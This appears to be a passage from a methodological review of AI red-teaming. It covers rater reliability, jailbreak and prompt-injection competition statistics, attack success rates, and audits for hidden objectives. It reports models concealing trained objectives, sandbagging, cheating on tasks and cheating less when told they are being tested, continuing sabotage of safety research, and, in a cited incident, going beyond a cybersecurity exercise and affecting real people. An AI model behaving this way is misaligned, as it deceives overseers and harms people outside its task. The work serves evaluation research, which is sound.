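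Jafari and colleagues also found that some of their three psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches, with one putting safety first, another putting the person's engagement first, and a third stressing cultural context. The average of their ratings may not match any psychiatrist's professional opinion.

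Adding raters helps when their disagreement is random. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters' scores has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.3, the average of ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.81. But if the raters disagree about values, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the average view among people like its members, and a panel of different people may produce a different average score.

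For alignment, it helps to separate questions of fact from questions of value. A rater with the full logs can usually tell whether a model claimed to have run code that it never ran, but whether a reply was harmful depends partly on values. A developer can settle which standard its raters should apply by writing it down, but users may not share that standard.

### Models as judges

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as a panel of raters. An automated attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with the same three models. Each rater scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the median became the panel's score. A conversation counted as a successful attack if the median reached 4, meaning that at least two raters gave the same reply a 4 or 5.

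Four conversations met this standard, and all three judges gave each of them at least a 4. Most disagreements between the judges were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which did not affect the count.

A median limits the effect of one outlying judge. If each judge were independently wrong in 10% of cases, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8%. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and the study had no human labels to check for this. Each judge also saw only the latest reply, so the panel could easily miss a failure that built up over several turns. The models sometimes judged their own replies, and 15 conversations were too few to show whether they favoured those replies.

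Wan and colleagues compared automated judges with only one person, the paper's first author. They applied eight methods to the same 1,040 replies: four prompts for GPT-4o, three trained classifiers and a list of refusal phrases. Agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. All eight methods agreed on 928 replies (89%), but they split on 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as failures.

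The worst performer, OpenAI's moderation tool, agreed with the human on 92% of replies, but it missed 35 of the 48 failures the human found and flagged 45 other replies, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The choice of judge could also change which model appeared to fail more often. The human found similar failure rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 (4.2% and 5.0%). The rates were 3.5% and 7.7% with the moderation tool, and 4.4% and 1.9% with a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

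People and models can also apply the same rules with different strictness. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, studied an AI player that often declared its quest in a text adventure complete when it wasn't. Raters looked for closing messages that covered up the unfinished quest with talk of meaning, legacy or sacrifice. On the same 28 cases, a human rater said yes to 26, two models said yes to 18 and 15, and Bronder, whose verdicts served as the reference, said yes to 21. Five raters, two human and three AI, all said yes to the same nine cases. Bronder concludes that the rules settled the clear cases but left each rater to decide how strict to be about the rest.

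The second human agreed with Bronder on 19 of the 28 cases (68%), but kappa was −0.13, slightly below chance. Another model had already flagged all 28 cases as likely positives, so most ratings were "yes" and the raters would often have agreed by chance. The same problem arises near the ceiling, where most ratings are "no". Bronder plans to include unflagged cases next time.

Raters agree more easily on rankings than on scores. In *CoMPASS* (2026), two model judges scored 800 red-team transcripts for signs that a chatbot was encouraging an unhealthy attachment. Their overall rankings had a correlation of 0.80, but the researchers warn that rank agreement alone overstates reliability. If one judge gave every transcript a point more than the other, the rankings would match perfectly, but a fixed cutoff would produce different failure rates. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy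 Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar pattern when a model judge rated interpretations of interviews. The judge broadly agreed with humans about which models did better, but its scores differed substantially from theirs. They recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, not to replace human judgement.

Model judges sometimes agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In Bentley's study, the model judge had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. The higher alpha doesn't make the model a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus of three people contains less random error than one person's rating and is therefore easier to agree with.

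### What improves agreement

Merging rating categories can raise agreement. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced five ratings to two, kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.49. But the merged ratings no longer reflect severity, and the result depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same scores from 1 to 5. When they counted scores of 3 and above as failures, the failure rate was 4.6% and kappa with the human labels was 0.65. When they counted only 5s, the failure rate fell to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31.

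Anchored scales, which describe in words what earns each score, have a mixed record. Bentley's clinicians agreed well when using one, but the psychiatrists in Jafari's study still disagreed despite having a calibrated rubric. In Wan's comparison, the judge that agreed most closely with the human gave yes/no answers and had explicit criteria in its prompt, but the prompts differed in other ways too. Bronder tested clearer instructions by giving the second human rater plainer rules for nine disputed cases. The rater changed two of seven "yes" verdicts and one of two control verdicts, and took 2.6 times as long per case. The plainer rules did not visibly improve agreement, but nine cases are too few to rule out a benefit.

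The evidence on how much training improves agreement is weaker. Bentley's clinicians all trained before they began, so their good agreement can't show how much the training contributed. The shift in one coder's threshold after a break is a reason to have even trained raters score some early transcripts again later in a study.

Adjudication gives each conversation a single verdict. Bentley's clinicians were unanimous on 75% of 450 ratings, and a two-to-one majority settled all the others except one three-way split. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, a third annotator helped resolve every disagreement. The final labels no longer show these disagreements, but another panel might have resolved them differently.

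A spread of ratings, such as "61 unsafe, 35 safe, 8 unsure", is more informative than the single verdict "unsafe" because it shows how much the raters disagreed. With only two raters, researchers can publish two failure rates, one counting conversations that either rater flagged and one counting only those that both flagged. Wan and colleagues similarly suggest trying more than one automated judge. If one model has fewer failures than another on every count, the raters' disagreements are less likely to explain the difference.

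## Whether the result can be repeated

A second team repeating the study could get a different failure rate even if every rater agreed about every transcript, because its testers would hold different conversations. Part of the difference would be due to chance, and the rest to the testers, the time they had, the model's settings and how each team counted attempts.

### Different testers

Much of the evidence on whether results can be repeated comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions with cash prizes for making AI models misbehave. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people took part and 1,179 of them broke a model at least once, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A team that recruited only from the other 3,329 would have seen no failures.

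Recruiting more people from the same place doesn't solve this. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) analyses experiments that follow one protocol but draw on different populations. Suppose that model A is harder to break than model B by a margin that varies across the groups a team might recruit, with mean θ and standard deviation σ. Even if each team held enough conversations to make sampling error within its group negligible, it would find A ahead with a probability of only Φ(θ/σ), which is 84% if θ equals σ and 69% if θ is half of σ.

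Results also depend on the instructions testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) varied the wording of the instructions in automated red teaming, and both the attacks and the harms they uncovered changed in number and kind. These were simulations, so they don't show how strongly the wording would affect human testers.

A comparison between two models is easier to repeat than either model's failure rate if every tester talks to both, because a skilled tester then raises both rates. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends such within-subject designs, along with standard protocols and clear reporting of who took part. If testers choose their own targets, a statistical adjustment can partly account for differences in their skill. LMSYS (2024), a group that ranks chatbots, scores its red-teaming game by estimating each player's strength,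 each model's strength and each prompt's difficulty together, much as item response theory separates a model's ability from an item's difficulty.

### Time and learning

Longer testing usually finds more failures. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten times the computing budget improved a model's performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore recommends describing such a score as performance under that budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. The same caution applies to red-teaming if testers were still finding new failures when the budget ran out.

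Testers also learn during a study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Successes against several models began to climb faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found approaches that worked and reused them. Over the whole competition, though, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

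A model added late is tested by people who have already practised on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier Gray Swan competition, warns that this may have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3. The rules of Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* limit the spread of methods. Each person may register only once, must send every message by hand, and may not share successful attacks until 30 days after the event. These rules don't stop testers from improving with practice, so a smaller study should randomise the order in which each tester tries the models.

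### Random replies and changing settings

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Against the Claude and GPT models, the repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time, about as often as against several much weaker models.

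Some drop in the success rate is inevitable because an attack enters the collection after succeeding once, and one that works only one time in five can do that by luck. The researchers ran each stored attack only once per model, and they say that several runs would be more reliable.

The model may also differ between the two studies. A developer can change a system prompt or add a filter without changing the product's name. The organisers of the injection competition asked developers to switch off such filters, so a team testing the ordinary products might find fewer failures. Reasoning settings can also matter. Stored attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Kimi K2 and 30% against the version that reasons before it answers.

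Even results on ordinary benchmarks can be hard to repeat. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at API providers, the companies that run a model and return its replies, as the biggest source of evaluation errors. In one case, Epoch AI averaged 16 runs of a model and still got a different score from other testers. It couldn't trace the exact cause because testers often don't report their prompt or their temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are.

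### What counts as one attempt

Participants in the injection competition could try an attack, look at the reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Individual models' results vary even more with the unit:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
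| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Stored attacks that worked when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude does better on every row, but by different margins. Its failure rate is about a seventeenth of Gemini's on the first row and about a third on the second.

Gray Swan has not always counted attempts in the same way. The 2025 report divides successes by user sessions, while the 2026 tracker counts every user message as an attempt. If a model fails once in 100 conversations of ten user messages each, the rate is 1% by the first method and 0.1% by the second. The 2025 competition had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%), and the November 2026 competition had 157,308 in 5.7 million (2.8%). Because the attempts were counted differently, the lower rate is not evidence that models have become safer.

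### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. An observed rate estimates an underlying probability. They say two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate validly measures its probability.

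A team has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals it is sampling from, and what the attacker knows and may do in order to define the probability. Two teams that differ on any of these are estimating different things, and larger samples won't make their results comparable. The researchers liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

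One of their examples is a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaking methods, ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. On one version of Meta's Llama 2, the new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31. But for the new method, the experimenters generated 392 replies to each request and judged the one an automated scorer ranked most harmful. For the older method, they generated a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

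Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone. Another study had put 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model once each, without any jailbreak, and reported a 31% success rate. Chouldechova's team sampled 50 replies to each request, at a setting that makes replies more random, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study had reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack might have come from asking 50 times.

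The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the requests or because of the judge. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate developers' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, the researchers found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable requests. Answering an acceptable request worsens a model's safety score.

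As for the judge, suppose a model's true failure rate is α, and the judge catches a share *t* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good replies. The expected measured rate is then

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

In one of the paper's examples, two models each fail half of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. But the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models, so one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. The problem gets worse near the ceiling. If a model fails in 0.2% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, the measured failure rate will be about 1.2% and roughly 85% of the flags will be false. A small difference in how often the judge wrongly flags each model's good conversations could then reverse the models' order.

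The two conditions apply when someone uses the count to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to find examples. If a tester gets a model to lie about its work once in a thousand conversations, the lie still happened, and the developer can investigate it without knowing how another team would have counted it.

### Repeating a 1% chance

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 1%, that is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. Two teams with equally skilled testers could therefore get different results for the same model, with one reporting that 10% of testers broke it and the other 63%, because the first allowed each tester ten attempts and the second allowed 100.

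The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 1% could also mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, repeating one randomly chosen request 100 times would succeed only 1% of the time, while trying 100 requests chosen independently at random would still succeed 63% of the time. Real models lie somewhere in between, so the formula gives the highest success rate that repeating a single request can reach at a given average rate. To find out where a model lies, a team has to send each request several times and publish the results for each one.

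*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that when Gray Swan tested models with stored attacks, a single query succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries per scenario, the success rate was close to 100% for most models.

### Many conversations with few testers

Conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other, since each tester has favourite topics and a certain level of skill. The within-tester correlation ρ measures how much more alike two conversations by one tester are than two by different testers. It is 0 if it makes no difference who held them and 1 if each tester always gets the same result. If every tester holds *m* conversations, *n* conversations carry about as much information as

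*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 40 testers hold ten conversations each and ρ is 0.1. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 400 conversations are worth about 211. If none of them contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/211, or about 1.4%, instead of the 0.75% that 400 independent conversations would allow.

A correlation of 0.1 may sound negligible, but near the ceiling it can mean that a few testers find everything. Imagine that one person in ten gets a model to fail in 10% of conversations and that nobody else ever succeeds. The average failure rate is 1% and ρ is about 0.09. A study with 400 independent conversations would miss this weakness completely only 1.8% of the time. With 40 testers drawn at random from this population, the chance of missing it is 6.8%. (The formula above would suggest about 11%, so it is a rule of thumb, and a pessimistic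 one here.)

More testers help more than additional conversations with the same testers. Doubling the number of conversations to 20 per tester would raise the effective number from 211 to 276, while doubling the number of testers would raise it to 421. The original 40 testers could never provide more information than 400 independent conversations, however many they held. If ρ was also 0.1 in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, 600 attacks by one of its busiest testers provided about as much information as ten attacks by ten different people.

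A team that sees no failures can't estimate ρ from its own results. It could use a value from an earlier study with similar testers, or publish the bound for several values of ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the bound in the example would be 4.1%.

### Replaying old attacks

Storing human testers' messages and sending them to every new model removes the variation between testers. All models get the same input, so any difference in the results comes from the models, their settings or chance. Another team can also run the same test a year later.

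Stored messages, like the items in the Red Team benchmark, can't adapt to a new model's replies. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks with non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. If many old attacks still work on a new model, that is strong evidence of a weakness, but if none work, the model may have become robust or may still be vulnerable to new attacks.

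Long conversations are especially hard to replay on a new model. If the experimenter sends the old transcript, the new model must continue from replies it might never have given. If the experimenter sends only the tester's messages and lets the new model answer each one, a later message may refer to something that isn't in the new model's replies. The injection competition avoided this problem because each attacker had only one turn.

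The result also depends on which models the stored attacks came from. In Dziemian's study, the 44 stored attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the collection came from less robust models, so a strong model can score well on it while facing few attacks designed for a model of its strength.

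Newer models have another advantage, since none of the stored attacks come from their own failures. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested in the competition, and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not. This advantage can't explain the whole gap. The researchers kept at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures. Even if all 369 worked again, the older model still failed on at least 36% of the others.

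### How Gray Swan makes competitions repeatable

Gray Swan combines live testing with replay. It runs a competition in which participants don't know which model they are attacking. In the 2025 competition, automated judges checked each submission, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could decide appeals. Gray Swan then filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of scenario and model. This reduced 1.8 million attempts to a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, which the researchers ran on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition.

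Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private to keep them out of training data and prevent misuse. After the injection competition, it published the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. Outside researchers can run their own attacks in that environment or ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set. The UK and US institutes received all the data, and each participating developer received the attacks on its own models. Sharing the attacks helps developers fix weaknesses, but later models may have been trained on them.

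New competitions supply fresh attacks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the injection competition in late 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports an October relaunch with $300,000 in prizes.

The tracker publishes rates from both the live competitions and the private tests. In the November competition, the rate per user message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On the private test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the "chance of a break within one attempt" is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 50 attempts would have a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. A low single-attempt rate can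 therefore still leave a persistent attacker with good odds. These rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because ordinary users aren't sending attacks.

Gray Swan's reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. It has 25 scenarios, and testers run each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. These rates are more relevant than jailbreak rates to misalignment on the model's own initiative, and the two kinds of rate shouldn't be averaged together.

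Measuring the attacker's cost also avoids the question of what counts as an attempt. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four models under identical conditions to find the price of reliably jailbreaking each. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, so if each attempt costs $2 and has a 1% chance of success, one success costs $200 on average. The price still depends on the attacker's skill.

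### What to record

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left red teaming out of its best-practice document on evaluations, so red teams can't simply follow it. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, discloses which evaluations it ran and with which frameworks, tools and settings. To repeat a study with human testers, a second team would also need to know how the first one recruited and paid its testers, their experience, their exact instructions, the time limit, and the order in which they talked to the models.

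The test report should give the model's exact version, the dates, the provider, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting, and any tools or filters. It should also define an attempt and a success, include abandoned conversations in the count, and give the judge's error rates separately for each model.

The most useful record is a table with one row per attempt, listing an anonymous code for the tester, the model, the goal, the number of messages and the verdict. Other researchers can use it to calculate the rate per message, per conversation or per tester, and to estimate ρ. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often cannot correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless the experimenters logged this much detail. The table can be public even if the transcripts are too dangerous to publish.

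A second team can follow the same procedure with new testers from a similar population and compare failure rates, though the conversations themselves will differ. The comparison has to allow for the correlation between conversations by the same tester (ρ). If each team has 40 testers who hold ten conversations each, ρ is 0.1 and the true failure rate is 2%, the difference between the teams' results has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so findings of 1% and 3% would be consistent.

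Rankings of models by robustness may be easier to reproduce than attack success rates. In the injection study, the replayed attacks succeeded far more often than the original attempts, but the Claude models were again the most robust and the open-weight models generally more vulnerable.

Individual failures can be checked too. The first team can restore the conversation to the point just before the failure and generate the next reply 100 times. If the model misbehaves in 80 of them, the behaviour is stable in that situation. If it misbehaves in only two, the failure was real but rare, and a second team that didn't see it has not contradicted the first. The second team can also start from a description of the failure, without the original wording, and see whether its own testers can bring out the same behaviour.

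## Whether conversation reveals misalignment

If testers find no misbehaviour in adversarial conversations with a model, they can conclude that it is aligned only by assuming that a flaw would have come up, that the model behaved as it would outside a test, and that they would have recognised the flaw. If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, testers would catch a real flaw only 34% of the time (0.7³).

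### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether conversation reveals a flaw by deliberately training a model to have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 such errors. One was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective when asked about it.

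Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had its weights and training data and could talk to it. All three found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and looking for interpretable patterns in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

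This team's failure is thin evidence against conversation, because no other team had to rely on it. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Still, it is plausible that relying on conversation contributed to the failure. A user might well notice chocolate in an odd place, but to find the objective, a team had to realise that the chocolate and many other oddities had a common cause.

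Models that hide their abilities are also hard to detect through conversation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluated ten detection methods in the sandbagging game that Taylor, Black and colleagues described. Methods that relied only on the models' inputs and outputs weren't enough, because a strong model that imitates a weak one well gives the same answers.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

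Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained four versions of a model to show each of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each one 16 times.

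When limited to what a person can do in a chat interface, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The test was lenient because the agent knew there was something to find and could submit ten guesses. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a skilled person might ask better questions. The 35.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often human testers would succeed.

The agent's success varied widely by behaviour. It identified models that withhold information from users who might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs, but models that agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It rarely found a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when the user discussed specific legislation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on one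 version of that model. Conversation seems to work well for finding flaws that appear in ordinary answers, but poorly when a flaw has a trigger that the tester doesn't think to mention.

Asking the models directly helped little because the researchers had trained them not to confess. The most successful tool bypassed the chat format by having a second model write many fragments of plain text for the target model to continue. The continuations sometimes revealed what the target had learned in training, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool forced the first words of the target's reply, also with a second model supplying many examples, and raised the success rate to 51.6%. Testers with only an ordinary chat window can't use either method.

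Extra access helped mainly with models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned theirs from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. The agent's success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

All these models had a flaw of roughly fixed strength. Experimenters could also train versions that flatter the user in 5%, 20% or 50% of replies and find the rate at which testers start to notice. If the same testers then found no flattery in a new model, that would be evidence against flattery above that rate, but not against less frequent flattery.

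### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a flaw from ordinary training might be more diffuse. This difference matters most for methods that look inside the model. Conversational testing depends more on how often the flaw appears and how well the model hides it. The main AuditBench models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so they were probably worse at hiding things. But they were also explicitly trained to deny their flaws, which a model with a natural flaw might not be.

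A natural failure occurred in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

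At that rate, ten runs of the exercise would reveal the behaviour at least once about 90% of the time, but a conversation about the exercise might never reveal it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation and also asked the model what the exercise allowed. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a tester who only talked to it would have heard the right answer. Eleos found a milder mismatch between statements and behaviour in Mythos Preview, whose stated preferences about tasks only weakly predicted its choices.

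Testers can better observe how a model acts by starting it partway through an episode. UK AISI gave several models unfinished work in which an attempt to sabotage AI safety research was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The institute had found no sabotage by Mythos Preview when nothing prompted it to sabotage. The test therefore exposed a weakness that testers would miss if they always began with a blank conversation. The 7% doesn't measure how often the model would start sabotage by itself, because the unfinished work strongly pushes it in that direction.

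### What the awareness figures measure

Even if a flaw could come up in conversation, the model may suppress it when it suspects a test. Two figures for such suspicion from 2026, 29% and 96%, measure different things, so they don't establish that it rose steeply.

The 29% comes from Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview. An automated investigator held conversations with the model, and Anthropic removed those in which the scenario mentioned testing. The researchers then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, applying it just before each reply, and a grader checked whether the translation described the situation as a test. 71.3% of the conversations showed no sign of unstated awareness of being tested, and the 29% is the remainder. Of the individual replies, 7.6% showed awareness, stated or unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

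In 96% of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2, a later model, considered whether it was in an evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

A model that considers this question may decide the answer is no. The 96% also comes from a single test, while the 29% is an average over many scenarios, some of which aroused much more suspicion than others. Anthropic found particularly high rates when a scenario involved shutdown, great autonomy with high stakes, or discovering something unethical during a harmless task.

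The length of each conversation or run also affects how likely it is to show awareness. If every reply independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, at least one sign of it would appear in 27% of conversations with four replies and 96% of those with 41. Real replies aren't independent, but the example shows how the same rate per reply could produce both headline figures.

Estimates of evaluation awareness depend on how it is measured. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum writer cheema (2026), discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, which requires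 internal signs that awareness affected a concrete choice.

| Model | Figure | What it counts | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 29% | Internal signs of awareness that the model didn't state | Conversation |
| Opus 4.6 | 80% | Correct identification of an evaluation | Evaluation |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | Awareness that the model disclosed | Interaction |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Audit transcript |
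| Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% | The model considered whether it was in an evaluation | Run of one test |

A trend is visible only where the measure stays the same. On Anthropic's stricter measure, the rate was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which is a rise but far from a tripling. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that awareness also rose in Chinese models, from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

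### How much awareness changes behaviour

Awareness of being tested matters for alignment testing only if the model acts on it. In the worst case, a model misbehaves at some rate in ordinary conversations but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *w* of the test conversations, *n* clean conversations (those without misbehaviour) count as only *n*(1 − *w*). With *w* at 29%, 300 clean conversations count as 213, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. With *w* at 96%, they count as 12, and the bound rises to about 22%.

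Models so far seem to fall well short of the worst case, though some do behave differently. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its audits. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful instructions. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the altered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Test awareness therefore explains at most some of the good results, unless the suppression was incomplete. Anthropic suppressed the patterns about as strongly as it could without making the model's output strange.

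The effect was larger in a small experiment on a later model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. A tester who revealed the test in this way would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

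Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI incident and the later simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. A model that thinks nothing is real may be more careless, so the failure rate in a test it recognises could be too high as well as too low. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of the direction or size of the effect.

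Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

### Whether human testers arouse less suspicion

People might make better testers than scripts if their messages look more like ordinary use. The closest evidence is a control in the Mythos Preview study. Anthropic examined about 2,700 replies in 465 transcripts from its internal use of Claude Code and found internal signs of test awareness in only seven (about 0.3%), none of which mentioned a test. The rate in the automated audits was 7.6%.

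This suggests that real work arouses little suspicion, but adversarial testers tend to bring up the subjects that aroused suspicion in the audits, such as shutdown. Anthropic cautions that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false suspicion than routine coding does.

A relaxed tone doesn't necessarily keep a model from suspecting a test either. In one audit, a simulated user who claimed to be a long-time meditator asked the model about its consciousness. The model answered in earnest and never mentioned a test, but a translation of its internal activity included the phrase "sophisticated manipulation test". The user was another AI model, so the example doesn't show whether a person would have seemed more genuine. The translation may also be unreliable, since a second internal measure of awareness agreed with it only weakly.

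A proper comparison would have people and scripts raise the same subjects with the same model, and measure its internal awareness of being tested in the same way for both. No published study seems to have done this, so the claim that human conversation avoids suspicion is only a plausible guess.

### Detecting deception in conversation

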